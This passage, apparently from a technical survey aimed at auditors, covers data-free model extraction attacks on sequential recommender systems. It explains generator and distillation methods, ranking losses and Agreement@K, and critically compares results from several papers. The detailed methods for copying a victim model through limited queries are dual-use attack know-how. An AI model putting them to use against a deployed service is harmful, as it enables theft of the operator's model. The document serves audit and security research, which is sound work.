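The second part, reinforced adversarial distillation, trains the generator to produce histories for which the surrogate's ranking differs as much as possible from the victim's list. The surrogate then trains to match the victim on those histories. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to produce new histories on which the two differ. This is meant to avoid using queries on histories that the surrogate already handles well.

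Truong and colleagues ran the same contest with images, but items can't be nudged as pixels can, so Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning. After the generator finishes a history, they measure the disagreement R between victim and surrogate and adjust the generator's parameters φ for each pick v_t by roughly

φ ← φ + γ · R · ∇ log G(v_t | v₁, …, v_{t−1}),

where G is the probability the generator gave to that pick and γ is the step size. The greater the disagreement, the more likely the generator becomes to make the same picks again. No gradient has to come from the victim. The price is that every item in a history gets the same credit, even if only one of them confused the surrogate. A fuller method would finish each partial history in many different ways to judge the picks separately, which Wang and colleagues rule out because an attacker has limited resources.

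Each round of training also includes stored earlier histories, because otherwise the surrogate might learn the latest difficult cases and forget the ordinary ones.

With a budget of 1,000 queries, Sim4Rec produced a closer copy than plain autoregressive data in every case tested. The cells give Agreement@10 for autoregressive data first and Sim4Rec second:

| Victim and surrogate | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
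|---|---|---|---|
| NARM copied by NARM | 0.689 / 0.710 | 0.611 / 0.642 | 0.364 / 0.398 |
| NARM copied by SASRec | 0.549 / 0.585 | 0.512 / 0.561 | 0.334 / 0.369 |
| SASRec copied by SASRec | 0.502 / 0.723 | 0.502 / 0.645 | 0.125 / 0.242 |
| SASRec copied by NARM | 0.354 / 0.644 | 0.187 / 0.579 | 0.075 / 0.192 |

The gain depends mostly on the victim, averaging 0.03 for NARM and 0.21 for SASRec. Wang and colleagues suggest that SASRec's lists lead to better synthetic data, but didn't test this separately. Sim4Rec also beat an earlier method, DFKD, by an average of 0.04 for NARM victims and 0.22 for SASRec, even though DFKD uses the victim's own parameters, which an outsider wouldn't have.

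Sim4Rec's advantage is largest when queries are scarce. For a SASRec victim on Beauty with a NARM surrogate, it reached an agreement of 0.109 with 500 queries, while the other methods stayed near zero. For a NARM victim with a SASRec surrogate, Sim4Rec reached 0.369 with 1,000 queries and only 0.374 with 2,000, while plain autoregressive generation needed 5,000 to reach about the same agreement.

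The paper doesn't state whether a query is a whole history or a single call, or how it splits the budget between building the first histories and the contest that follows. An auditor repeating the experiment has to decide both, because the generator's training data also comes from the victim.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the average loss in agreement:

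| Part removed | Average loss in Agreement@10 |
|---|---|
| Penalty for frequently used items | 0.066 |
| Penalty for repeats within a history | 0.049 |
| All pre-training on controlled histories | 0.147 |
| The contest between generator and surrogate | 0.065 |

Starting from plausible histories mattered more than searching for difficult ones. In plots of the Steam data, histories from a generator trained only through the contest drifted away from the real ones. The two models disagreed on these histories, but a surrogate gains little from matching the victim on histories that no customer would have. Too much pre-training also hurt, because the generator then stayed close to its first examples and explored less during the contest.

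### Choosing between realism and coverage

A surrogate can learn how the victim responds to an item only if the item appears in the generated data. Random histories help with this because they cover the whole catalogue. But researchers usually test the surrogate on real customers' histories, which favours generated data that resembles those histories.

Two studies found opposite rankings for random and autoregressive data. On Steam and Beauty, the two datasets they share, Yue and colleagues report an average Agreement@10 of 0.41 for random data and 0.53 for autoregressive data, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.66 for random data and 0.57 for autoregressive data. Both used 5,000 histories of 50 items and the same three models, but they trained their surrogates differently. The results for random data differed far more between the studies than those for autoregressive data, so either paper's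 ranking may not hold under another training set-up.

The size of the catalogue is a better guide. With 5,000 random histories of 200 films, each film in MovieLens-1M occurs about 290 times, so the attacker doesn't need to worry about coverage and can concentrate on realistic sequences. With 5,000 histories of 50 products, each Beauty product occurs fewer than five times even if the draws are uniform, and autoregressive generation will leave out many products.

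How much the victim's recommendations depend on item order also matters. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the items in input histories and measured how much of the top 100 stayed the same. BERT4Rec kept more than 98% of its list on Beauty and Games but only 66% on Steam. NARM and SASRec kept between 67% and 80% on all three. An attacker has little reason to imitate realistic order when the victim treats a history as an unordered collection, and for BERT4Rec on Beauty, random histories produced a better copy than LLM4MEA. An operator can run this shuffling test on its own model in minutes, before using any of the query budget.

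If neither check is conclusive, a mixture is the safer choice, and the LLM4MEA results suggest that even a modest share of random histories can help. The right share depends on what the copy is for. If it is meant to imitate the lists that most customers see, most of the queries should use realistic histories. An auditor testing whether someone could use a copy to promote the map needs histories that include maps, and the victim's own lists may never supply one.

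## Training the surrogate from ranked lists

By this stage the attacker has several thousand histories and the lists the victim returned as each one grew. Training the surrogate means adjusting its parameters until it gives similar lists for the same histories.

People usually train one model to imitate another by knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives item i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training minimises

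−Σ pᵢ · log qᵢ

over the whole catalogue, and the total is smallest when every q equals its p.

A ranked list does not include the values of p. Suppose a victim returns the list stove, lantern, boots for the history tent, sleeping bag. Its probabilities for the three items might be 60%, 25% and 5%, or 12%, 11% and 10%. The list is the same in both cases, even though the stove is far ahead in the first and the items are nearly tied in the second. The attacker also learns nothing about the items below the cut-off, except that they scored lower than the boots.

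Yue and colleagues trained the surrogate on comparisons between items instead of probabilities. An attacker could still fit the list into the formula by counting the top item as the only right answer, but this would ignore the other 99 items in a list of 100. Making up a probability for each rank would use the whole list, but the surrogate would then learn the attacker's guess about the victim's confidence.

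### A loss made of comparisons

The attacker can't see the victim's scores but can see all of the surrogate's. Let s₁, …, s_k be the surrogate's scores for the k listed items, arranged in the victim's order, and let n₁, …, n_k be its scores for k items drawn uniformly at random. The loss is

L = 1/(k−1) · Σ max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + 1/k · Σ max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂),

where the first sum runs over the k − 1 neighbouring pairs on the list and the second over all k listed items. The order part requires each listed item to outscore the next one by at least λ₁. The list part requires each listed item to outscore a random item by at least λ₂. A comparison that meets its margin costs nothing, and one that falls short costs the shortfall.

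Suppose the surrogate gives the stove, lantern and boots scores of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, and the random items are a paperback (0.3), a map (1.2) and socks (0.8). With the margins Yue and colleagues used for Steam, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.0, the comparisons work out like this:

| Comparison | Required lead | Actual lead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove over lantern | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Lantern over boots | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
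| Stove over paperback | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Lantern over map | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Boots over socks | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The order part is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, the list part is (0 + 0 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.27, and the total is about 0.72.

Training lowers the loss by raising the stove's score and lowering the lantern's, to correct their order, and by moving the boots' and socks' scores further apart, to keep the socks off the list. If the scores could move independently, a step of size 0.3 would change the stove's score to 2.15, the lantern's to 2.25, the boots' to 1.1 and the socks' to 0.7, and the loss would fall to 0.50. In a real model the scores depend on shared parameters, so correcting one item's score also changes the scores of other items.

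The loss does not penalise one mistake in this example. The map scores higher than the boots, although the victim listed the boots and not the map. Each random item is compared with only one listed item, and the map happened to be paired with the lantern. New random draws would eventually pair it with the boots. Comparing only neighbours on the list also reduces the number of comparisons. A list of 100 items has 4,950 possible pairs, but if all 99 neighbouring pairs are in the right order, so is the whole list.

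The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the result. A surrogate can reach a loss of zero with weights and scores quite different from the victim's, although Yue and colleagues describe the attack as stealing a model's weights.

Training the surrogate also requires choosing the margins λ₁ and λ₂. Yue and colleagues set them empirically, at 0.75 and 1.5 for MovieLens-1M, 0.5 and 1.0 for Steam, and 0.5 and 0.5 for Beauty. A data-free attacker would have to set them without real histories, for example by holding back some of the victim's outputs and checking which margins produce the surrogate that predicts them best. An auditor who tunes the margins on customers' histories is testing the recommender against an attacker who has more information than a data-free one.

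### Many examples from one history

Yue and colleagues split each generated history into prefixes. For example, a history of tent, sleeping bag, stove and lantern becomes three training examples: the first two items, the first three and all four, each paired with the list the victim returned at that point. A history of T items gives T − 1 examples, so 5,000 histories of 200 films each give 995,000.

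With lists of 100 items, each example contains 99 order comparisons and 100 comparisons with random items. One pass through the MovieLens data therefore makes about 198 million comparisons, which helps explain how 5,000 histories can train a usable copy. However, this number overstates the variety in the data, because successive prefixes of a history differ by only one item.

The longest prefix also needs the list returned after the last item, which takes one extra call per history.

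### Where the comparisons fall short

The order part gives every neighbouring pair the same weight. Swapping the top two items adds as much to the loss as swapping items 99 and 100 by the same amount, although people focus much more on the top of a list. With lists of 100, 90 of the 99 pairs include an item ranked below tenth, so most of the order part concerns places that Agreement@10 doesn't measure.

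Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to training on relative order for this reason, and also because it discards how strongly the victim prefers each item. They say the resulting signal is sparse and often leads to unstable or overfitted surrogates, and their attack trains on continuous values instead. The attacker has to estimate these values because the victim in this setting returns only ranks.

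A fixed margin also imposes an arbitrary scale. With λ₁ = 0.5, the order part of the loss reaches zero only if the top item on a list of 100 outscores the last by at least 49.5. This requirement is the same whether the victim scored one item far above the rest or scored them all almost equally. If the scores were almost equal, much of the order is close to accidental, and a surrogate trained to reproduce it learns noise.

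Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *BAHSD* that this happens with sparse histories of rarely chosen items, for which the victim's predictions are flat and noisy. Dense histories of popular items instead bias the copy towards local patterns. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose adapting the distillation to the type of history. In an audit, it makes sense to report agreement separately for popular and rare items, since a good average could hide poor copying of the rare ones.

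Zhang and colleagues mention another variant of the penalty, used in ME-MIA, an attack that tries to identify users whose histories were in the training data. It combines the margin penalty with BPR (Bayesian personalised ranking). The BPR penalty is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the lead of the item that should rank higher. In the example above, the stove trails the lantern by 0.4, which gives a penalty of 0.91. The lantern leads the boots by 1.4, which still gives a penalty of 0.22. With BPR, a pair in the right order therefore continues to influence training, whereas the margin penalty falls to zero once the lead is large enough.

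### Choosing the surrogate's architecture

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to guess which one to use for the surrogate. Yue and colleagues tested NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec as surrogates for victims of each of these three architectures. NARM was the best surrogate on average, with an Agreement@10 of 0.597, compared with 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec.

In the same study, the average was 0.574 when the surrogate always had the victim's architecture. An attacker who always used NARM would therefore have done slightly better on average than one who always matched the victim's architecture. Part of the reason is that BERT4Rec was a poor surrogate even when the victim was also BERT4Rec.

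Zhao and colleagues, however, found that copying worked best when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture. Zhang and Liu found the same, and that NARM was the best surrogate when the architectures differed. Knowing the target's architecture probably helps in most cases, but Yue and colleagues' results show that keeping it secret gives little protection.

An attacker can also try several surrogate architectures, because training each one on the victim's saved answers requires no new queries. The attacker can then compare the surrogates on answers held back from training to see which copies the victim best. This doesn't work as well for Sim4Rec, whose generator produces new queries in response to the surrogate's mistakes, so each candidate would need its own set of queries. In an audit, a surrogate with the victim's architecture can simulate a well-informed attacker, and NARM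 is a reasonable choice for simulating an uninformed one.

### A surrogate built on a graph

The models above all process a history in order. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, by Wang and colleagues, instead uses a graph-convolution surrogate, from the same family as LightGCN. They compared surrogate architectures and found this kind the most effective. Their method, DBGRME, tries to solve two problems with earlier attacks. Those attacks needed some of the victim's data or a substitute for it, and their surrogates overfitted, learning quirks of the generated data and doing worse on other data.

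DBGRME has two components. An interaction generator produces artificial user–item interactions, so the attacker needs no real ones. The surrogate then learns from these using a form of graph convolution that Wang and colleagues designed to generalise beyond the generated data.

Graph convolution might help because it computes an item's vector partly from the other items that the same users chose. If the map appears in only a few generated histories, its vector can still draw on the boots and compass that appear with it. A recurrent network or transformer has no such link built in, and has to learn the map's vector from the few examples that include it.

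Wang and colleagues report that DBGRME beat "PTQ" methods, which need data, by 17.4% when the victim was LightGCN. A score of 0.50 would rise to about 0.59 if this is a relative improvement, or to about 0.67 if it means percentage points.

The label PTQ resembles the names of two attacks in *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (2023), PTD and PTAQ. PTD relies on a small amount of the victim's data. PTAQ also uses query answers and auxiliary data (interactions from another source that cover the same items), and it did best in every scenario tested. Against LMF, a matrix-factorisation model, PTD's stealing performance was 27.47% on MovieLens-1M and 45.37% on the shopping dataset Ta-feng, but only 1.81% on Steam. If PTQ is the version with queries but no auxiliary data, as the name suggests, the 17.4% is not a gain over the strongest attack in this family.

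The choice of victim also favours DBGRME. LightGCN is itself a graph-convolution model, so its architecture is closely related to the surrogate's, and some of the gain may come from that. The result gives little reason to expect the same improvement against SASRec, which takes the order of items into account.

Recommenders that ignore the order of a user's interactions seem to need attacks designed for them. In *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System*, an attack designed for sequential recommenders performed poorly against such models on several datasets. The paper limits the number of queries, and the sequential attack depends on sending many.

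LightGCN has no vector for a new user, so it can't return a list for an invented history until the operator supplies a vector. The audit should state how the operator does this. If the method involves retraining, the queries change the model under test.

### Starting from a few real histories

Zhang and Liu consider an attacker who has up to 10% of the real interaction data, but do not address how the attacker obtained it. Their few-shot method uses this data as a guide for generating artificial histories, and adds a correction to the loss.

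They first split the real histories into prefixes and check whether the item that the user actually chose next is on the victim's list. If it is, the prefix goes into an exploitation set, which represents continuing interests. If not, it goes into an exploration set, which represents a change of interest. Two small models learn from these examples:

- The sampler picks an item from the victim's list. It uses self-attention to condense the history into a vector, multiplies that by the vector of each listed item, and turns the results into probabilities. In training, the item that the user really chose should get a high probability and the rest of the list low ones.
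- The signal module decides whether the next item should come from the list at all, or at random from the whole catalogue. In the outdoor shop, this is how a map could enter a history even if the victim never recommends one.

Sorting the real prefixes requires the victim's list for each one. A tenth of MovieLens-1M is about 100,000 interactions, or roughly 100,000 lists. Zhang and Liu count only synthetic sequences as queries, so their budget of 5,000 queries appears not to include these lists.

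The correction to the loss, called bidirectional repair loss, applies to items that the surrogate ranks too low or too high compared with the victim. Suppose the victim ranks the lantern 20th and the surrogate ranks it 33rd. The program starts at the surrogate's 20th item and, if necessary, moves down until it finds one that isn't on the victim's list. It then penalises the surrogate unless the lantern outscores that item by at least 0.5. A similar penalty is supposed to push down an item that the surrogate ranks too high.

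The description is a better guide for implementation than the printed formulas, including Zhang and Liu's version of the main loss. Together, a minus sign in front of the penalties and reversed differences leave a badly misordered pair uncorrected and push a correctly ordered pair apart without limit.

The cells below give Agreement@10 for, in order, plain autoregressive data, the same method with repair loss added, and the complete few-shot method with 10% of the real data. The surrogate has the same architecture as the victim in every case.

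| Model | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.740 / 0.746 / 0.752 | 0.698 / 0.712 / 0.769 | 0.410 / 0.426 / 0.651 |
| SASRec | 0.664 / 0.665 / 0.733 | 0.704 / 0.706 / 0.711 | 0.361 / 0.362 / 0.371 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.605 / 0.605 / 0.609 | 0.664 / 0.664 / 0.669 | 0.285 / 0.341 / 0.520 |

The complete method raises the average from 0.570 to 0.643. Nearly three-quarters of that gain comes from two cases, NARM and BERT4Rec on Beauty, the dataset where plain autoregressive histories leave out the most products. In five of the nine cases the gain is about 0.01 or less.

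Repair loss on its own adds only 0.011 on average, and more than half of that gain comes from BERT4Rec on Beauty. Zhang and Liu ran the plain autoregressive attack with the same datasets, models and budget as Yue and colleagues, and the two sets of results differ by an average of 0.008. A gain of 0.011 is therefore hard to tell from ordinary variation between runs.

The settings also suggest that the two corrections had little effect. For NARM on MovieLens-1M, their best weights were about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. If the lantern trailed the other item by 0.5, its penalty would be 1.0 before weighting and 0.00001 after, compared with a main loss of 0.72 in the earlier example. Across all 25 combinations of weights that Zhang and Liu tried, agreement stayed between 0.7491 and 0.7523. These numbers don't support their conclusion that repair loss significantly improves extraction.

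The real histories matter more, although the amount seems to matter little. Going from 1% of the data to 10% raised agreement by an average of only 0.01. Even with 10%, the sampler wasn't very accurate, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a measure labelled "Auc". If that means the usual area under the curve, guessing would score 0.5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from mixing random items into the histories, which also helped Zhao and colleagues. Zhang and Liu didn't test a fixed random mixture with no real data, which would have separated the two effects.

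They also say that their method beats both random and autoregressive generation outright, which holds for Agreement@10 but not for how well the surrogate recommends. On Beauty, the few-shot SASRec surrogate had an NDCG@10 of 0.252, compared with 0.304 for one trained on random histories. But in three of the nine cases, the surrogate had a higher Recall@10 than the victim. Zhang and Liu suggest that the victim's training data is noisy, and that a model of similar size may learn more efficiently from the victim's lists than from that data.

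To keep the comparison fair, Zhang and Liu never trained the surrogate on the real histories. A real attacker who had some of them would have no reason to leave them out, and the victim's answers to real histories are probably the best training examples available. The results may therefore underestimate how much a small leak of interaction data would help an attacker. An operator worried about such a leak could repeat the audit with 1% of its own log added to the surrogate's training data.

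## Judging how faithful the surrogate is

A surrogate can recommend well and still be a poor copy of the victim. The attacker's goal determines whether good recommendations or a close copy matters more, so an audit should measure both.

### Agreement@K

Yue and colleagues define Agreement@K, the overlap between the two models' top K items, as

Agreement@K = |B ∩ W| / K,

where B is the victim's top K for a given history and W is the surrogate's, and they average it over users. Suppose the camper goes on to buy the rucksack, and two surrogates return these lists for the camper's history:

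| Rank | Victim | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head torch | Map | Rucksack |
| 2 | Water filter | Head torch | Socks |
| 3 | Rucksack | Water filter | Gas canister |
| 4 | Map | Compass | Head torch |
| 5 | Paperback | Paperback | Towel |

Copy A shares four items with the victim, so its Agreement@5 is 0.8. Copy B shares only the head torch and the rucksack, so it scores 0.4. But copy B puts the rucksack first and has a Recall@5 of 1, while copy A leaves it out and has a Recall@5 of 0.

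Some published surrogates resemble copy B. In Sim4Rec, Wang and colleagues trained a NARM surrogate for Steam on random histories. It had the same Recall@10 as the victim, 0.846, but an Agreement@10 of only 0.587. One of Yue and colleagues' SASRec surrogates for Beauty had a higher Recall@10 than its victim, 0.505 against 0.494, but shared fewer than four of the victim's top ten items. Other surrogates resemble copy A. A BERT4Rec surrogate that Zhao and colleagues trained for Beauty shared 70% of the victim's top ten, but its Recall@10 was only 59% of the victim's.

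Agreement@K does not depend on the order of items within the top K, so with K = 10, a copy that reversed the victim's top ten would still score 1. It also penalizes every wrong item equally, whether the victim ranked it 11th or last. Reporting Agreement@1 as well helps with the first problem, because it measures how often the two models choose the same top item.

Two unrelated lists of ten films from the MovieLens-1M catalogue would have an expected agreement of 10/3,416, or about 0.003. Almost any surrogate beats that, so chance agreement is a weak baseline. If a shop recommends the same bestsellers to most customers, a copy that showed everyone those bestsellers would score well without learning anything about individual histories. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues include such a copy as a baseline, but an auditor can compute its score from the victim's saved lists without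 training a model.

### Ranking one item against a hundred

Both papers calculate Recall@10 against 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue, which changes what it measures. If the held-out item ranks r in a catalogue of n items, each random item outranks it with probability p = (r − 1)/(n − 1). The item counts as a hit if no more than nine of the 100 outrank it, so

P(hit) = Σ C(100, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to 9.

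For the 54,542 products in Beauty, the formula gives these chances:

| Rank in the whole catalogue | In the true top ten? | Chance of a hit against 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | No | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | No | 56% |
| 10,000 | No | 0.7% |

On Beauty, sampled Recall@10 measures roughly how often the right product is in the top tenth of the catalogue. A product ranked thousandth counts the same as one ranked tenth, even though no shopper would scroll that far.

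Sampling can also reverse a comparison between two recommenders. Suppose the first ranks the right product first for 10% of users and 20,000th for everyone else, while the second always ranks it 1,000th. Over the whole catalogue, Recall@10 is 10% for the first and 0% for the second. When the right product is ranked against only 100 random items, Recall@10 is about 10% for the first and almost 100% for the second. Krichene and Rendle showed more generally in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020) that sampled metrics can put two recommenders in the wrong order even on average over many draws, and that different metrics become harder to tell apart as the sample gets smaller.

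This means that a surrogate could keep most of the victim's sampled recall while losing much more of its accuracy in the ten places that customers see. It may also help explain how a BERT4Rec surrogate could share 70% of the victim's top ten but lose 41% of its recall. The surrogate learned from lists of 100 items, but sampled recall on Beauty depends on the order of the first several thousand.

Yue and colleagues' paper is not entirely clear about whether they also computed agreement on the 101 candidates. If they had, two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top ten. For one of their surrogates, agreement was only 0.043, so they probably used the whole catalogue. An auditor should use the whole catalogue for both measures. For Beauty, that takes about 2.2 billion scores per model, which is manageable when each score is a single inner product.

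### Results with 5,000 histories

Yue and colleagues trained surrogates on 5,000 random or 5,000 autoregressive histories for each of three datasets and three models, with the same architecture for surrogate and victim. The table averages the results over NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec:

| Dataset | Victim's Recall@10 | Recall@10, random | Recall@10, autoregressive | Agreement@10, random | Agreement@10, autoregressive |
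|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.536 | 0.667 |
| Steam | 0.848 | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.563 | 0.697 |
| Beauty | 0.509 | 0.429 | 0.446 | 0.256 | 0.358 |

Yue and colleagues report that the surrogates kept about 94.5% of the victims' Recall@10 on average. Calculating the share separately from their results gives 94.8% for random data and 94.4% for autoregressive data, so the two are about equally good by this measure. Autoregressive data is clearly better on Agreement@10, with an average of 0.574 compared with 0.452 for random data. A typical surrogate built with autoregressive data therefore shares between five and six of the victim's top ten items.

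The gap is wider for the top item alone, where agreement averages 0.316 for random data and 0.483 for autoregressive data. The BERT4Rec surrogates for Steam show this most clearly. The surrogate trained on random histories found about half of the victim's top ten but ranked the same item first only 20% of the time, compared with 71% for the surrogate trained on autoregressive histories.

Random data did win in one of the nine cases. For NARM on Beauty it reached 0.511, against 0.425 for autoregressive data.

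### A re-run in which random data does better

In their 2025 tests of LLM4MEA, Zhao and colleagues repeated both older methods with the same budget and architectures, but with Games in place of MovieLens. As a reference, they trained surrogates on an equally limited number of real customers' histories. Averaged over the three architectures, Agreement@10 was:

| Dataset | Random | Autoregressive | LLM4MEA | Real histories |
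|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.656 | 0.387 | 0.678 | 0.688 |
| Games | 0.560 | 0.561 | 0.633 | 0.670 |
| Steam | 0.665 | 0.747 | 0.781 | 0.784 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.565 | 0.697 | 0.714 |

Random data beat the 2021 method's autoregressive data overall, but only because of the Beauty dataset. The two tied on Games, and autoregressive data was clearly better on Steam. Without Beauty, the averages are 0.613 for random data and 0.654 for autoregressive data. Random data's overall lead also almost disappears for the top item, where the averages are 0.493 and 0.484.

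LLM4MEA beat the real histories on all three datasets when the model was NARM, so the real histories aren't an upper limit. The comparison uses the same number of histories for both, but the synthetic data has far more interactions to learn from. On Beauty, 5,000 real histories of about nine items each contain some 44,000 interactions, while 5,000 generated histories of 50 items contain 250,000.

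LLM4MEA's lead also depends on the measure. Of the three data-free methods, surrogates trained on uniform random histories kept the most of the victims' Recall@10, at 90%, compared with 88% for LLM4MEA and 81% for autoregressive data.

Zhao and colleagues report that LLM4MEA improved Agreement@10 over autoregressive data by 37.74%, but the two averages in the table differ by 23%. Averaging the nine percentage gains gives about 39%, close to the published figure, and a 176% gain for BERT4Rec on Beauty raises that average. On Games and Steam together, the improvement is 8%. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that their training method raised Agreement@10 on Beauty by 23% over the 2021 attack. That matches their result for NARM, but the gains for SASRec and BERT4Rec were 2% and 6%.

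### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies share the Steam and Beauty datasets. Here are their Agreement@10 results side by side:

| Victim and surrogate | Random, Yue and colleagues | Random, Zhao and colleagues | Autoregressive, Yue and colleagues | Autoregressive, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, Steam | 0.642 | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.556 | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
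| BERT4Rec, Steam | 0.490 | 0.584 | 0.667 | 0.729 |
| NARM, Beauty | 0.511 | 0.626 | 0.425 | 0.321 |
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.213 | 0.641 | 0.357 | 0.597 |
| BERT4Rec, Beauty | 0.043 | 0.701 | 0.291 | 0.244 |

On Steam, autoregressive data is better than random data for every model in both studies. On Beauty, the studies' results differ widely. The top ten of a BERT4Rec surrogate trained on random histories shares, on average, less than half an item with the victim's top ten in one study and seven items in the other.

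Several differences between the studies could contribute to this:

- The training settings differ. Yue and colleagues used batches of 128 examples, and Zhao and colleagues used 512 or 1,024 and trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data).
- So does the way of choosing which saved version of the surrogate to keep. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 2021 method checks whether the surrogate predicts a single held-back item from the generated history. They instead compare the surrogate's whole list with the victim's. In a random history the held-back item has nothing to do with the victim's recommendations, so the older check would give almost no guidance for random data.
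- The victims were not identical. On Beauty, Zhao and colleagues' SASRec victim had a Recall@10 of 0.441, against 0.494 in the earlier study, and their BERT4Rec victim had 0.494 against 0.515.
- Zhao and colleagues' BERT4Rec victim for Beauty almost ignored the order of items, and Yue and colleagues didn't report the same test for theirs.

None of these explanations can be confirmed from the published numbers, though some can be narrowed down. The NARM victims for Beauty had the same recall in both studies, 0.518, yet the results rose by 0.115 for random data and fell by 0.104 for autoregressive data, so a weaker victim can't be the whole explanation. A more generous way of computing agreement can't be either, because it should also have raised BERT4Rec's autoregressive score, which fell.

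Later papers don't settle the matter. Zhang and Liu re-ran the autoregressive attack and came close to Yue and colleagues' numbers on Beauty, which suggests that the numbers are reproducible with similar settings. In Sim4Rec, Wang and colleagues found autoregressive data better than random data in all six cases with matching architectures, but they used only 1,000 queries. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper gives new Beauty results for the 2021 attack of 0.381, 0.423 and 0.342 for the three models. However, most of its results for that attack on the other two datasets are identical to the 2021 ones, and it doesn't test random data.

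An experiment could separate the causes, because both teams have released their code. Yue, He and colleagues' repository, *RecSys-Model-Extraction-Attack*, has separate commands for training a victim and copying it, so a researcher could train one BERT4Rec victim on Beauty, keep it fixed, and change the surrogate's batch size, training time and selection rule one at a time.

An attacker can try both kinds of data, so an auditor should too, and should report the higher agreement as the risk. The auditor should also repeat each run with different random seeds, because both papers give a single number for each case and don't indicate how much it would vary.

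### How much the random histories add

Zhao and colleagues tested LLM4MEA without its added random histories, which lets us split its gain over autoregressive data on each dataset into a part from those histories and a part from the language model. The language model's part includes the effect of shuffling the lists.

| Dataset | Autoregressive | Gain from the language model | Gain from random histories | LLM4MEA |
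|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.387 | 0.048 | 0.242 | 0.678 |
| Games | 0.561 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.633 |
| Steam | 0.747 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.781 |
| Average | 0.565 | 0.031 | 0.102 | 0.697 |

The random histories account for about 77% of the average gain and 83% of the gain on Beauty. On Games, the random histories and the language model contribute almost equally, so the language model may help more on a catalogue of that size, although 0.034 is a small gain from a single run.

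Mixing doesn't always help. For BERT4Rec on Games, the mixture gave an agreement of 0.512, lower than the language model's histories alone (0.532) or random histories alone (0.564).

A few short histories from real users seem to serve much the same purpose as random ones. When Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker some real histories, agreement rose from 0.565 to 0.651 for the autoregressive method but stayed at about 0.70 for LLM4MEA. They suggest that the random histories partly offset the benefit of real data, since both contain items the victim's lists would miss. The random histories also replaced some of the real ones in this test.

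### Sparse data

Surrogates for Beauty are the least faithful in most of these experiments, and Yue and colleagues suspected that this was because the training data is sparse. Sparsity is the share of possible user–item pairs that are missing from the log. In Beauty it is 99.98%, because the average customer has interacted with about nine of 54,542 products.

To test this, they built denser versions of Beauty by k-core filtering. This removes every user and item with fewer than k interactions, then repeats the check, because each removal can leave others below the limit. They trained new victims on the filtered data and copied them with 5,000 autoregressive histories. Agreement@10 was:

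| k | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.651 | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| 6 | 0.614 | 0.744 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| 7 | 0.726 | 0.782 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| 8 | 0.690 | 0.791 | 0.717 | 0.733 |

Even the 5-core version is much easier to copy than the original Beauty data, where average agreement was 0.358. Agreement rises as k increases from 5 to 7 and changes little after that.

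Yue and colleagues conclude that density matters for extraction, but filtering also shrinks the catalogue. With fewer products, each one appears more often in the same 5,000 histories, and the victim's lists of 100 show a larger share of the catalogue. The experiment can't separate these effects from that of density itself. Removing users or interactions while keeping the same items would better isolate density.

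Sparsity also fails to put the datasets in the right order. Steam is sparser than MovieLens-1M, yet its victims were slightly easier to copy. The number of interactions per item fits better:

| Dataset | Sparsity | Interactions per item | Agreement@10, Yue and colleagues | Agreement@10, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 99.90% | 323 | 0.697 | 0.747 |
| MovieLens-1M | 95.16% | 293 | 0.667 | – |
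| Games | 99.95% | 12 | – | 0.561 |
| Beauty | 99.98% | 6.5 | 0.358 | 0.387 |

The agreement values are averages for autoregressive data. Four datasets can't establish a rule, and the two at the bottom also have the largest catalogues. One plausible reason for the pattern is that a victim trained on only six interactions with a product has little basis for ranking it, so the product's position may be partly accidental and hard for a copy to predict. Operators can calculate the number of interactions per product from their own log before an audit. A high value would be a reason to expect close copies, but a low one doesn't guarantee safety, given how well random histories did on Beauty in the later study.

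### More queries

Yue and colleagues varied the query budget on all three datasets and found that agreement rose quickly at first, then levelled off. Wang and colleagues found that agreement on Beauty also rose between 500 and 5,000 queries for every method they tested.

Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of what the extra queries are worth. The table shows Agreement@10 with Wang and colleagues' 1,000 queries and Yue and colleagues' 5,000:

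| Victim and surrogate | Random, 1,000 | Random, 5,000 | Autoregressive, 1,000 | Autoregressive, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM, MovieLens-1M | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.689 | 0.747 |
| NARM, Steam | 0.587 | 0.642 | 0.611 | 0.722 |
| NARM, Beauty | 0.326 | 0.511 | 0.364 | 0.425 |
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 0.332 | 0.516 | 0.502 | 0.662 |
| SASRec, Steam | 0.206 | 0.556 | 0.502 | 0.702 |
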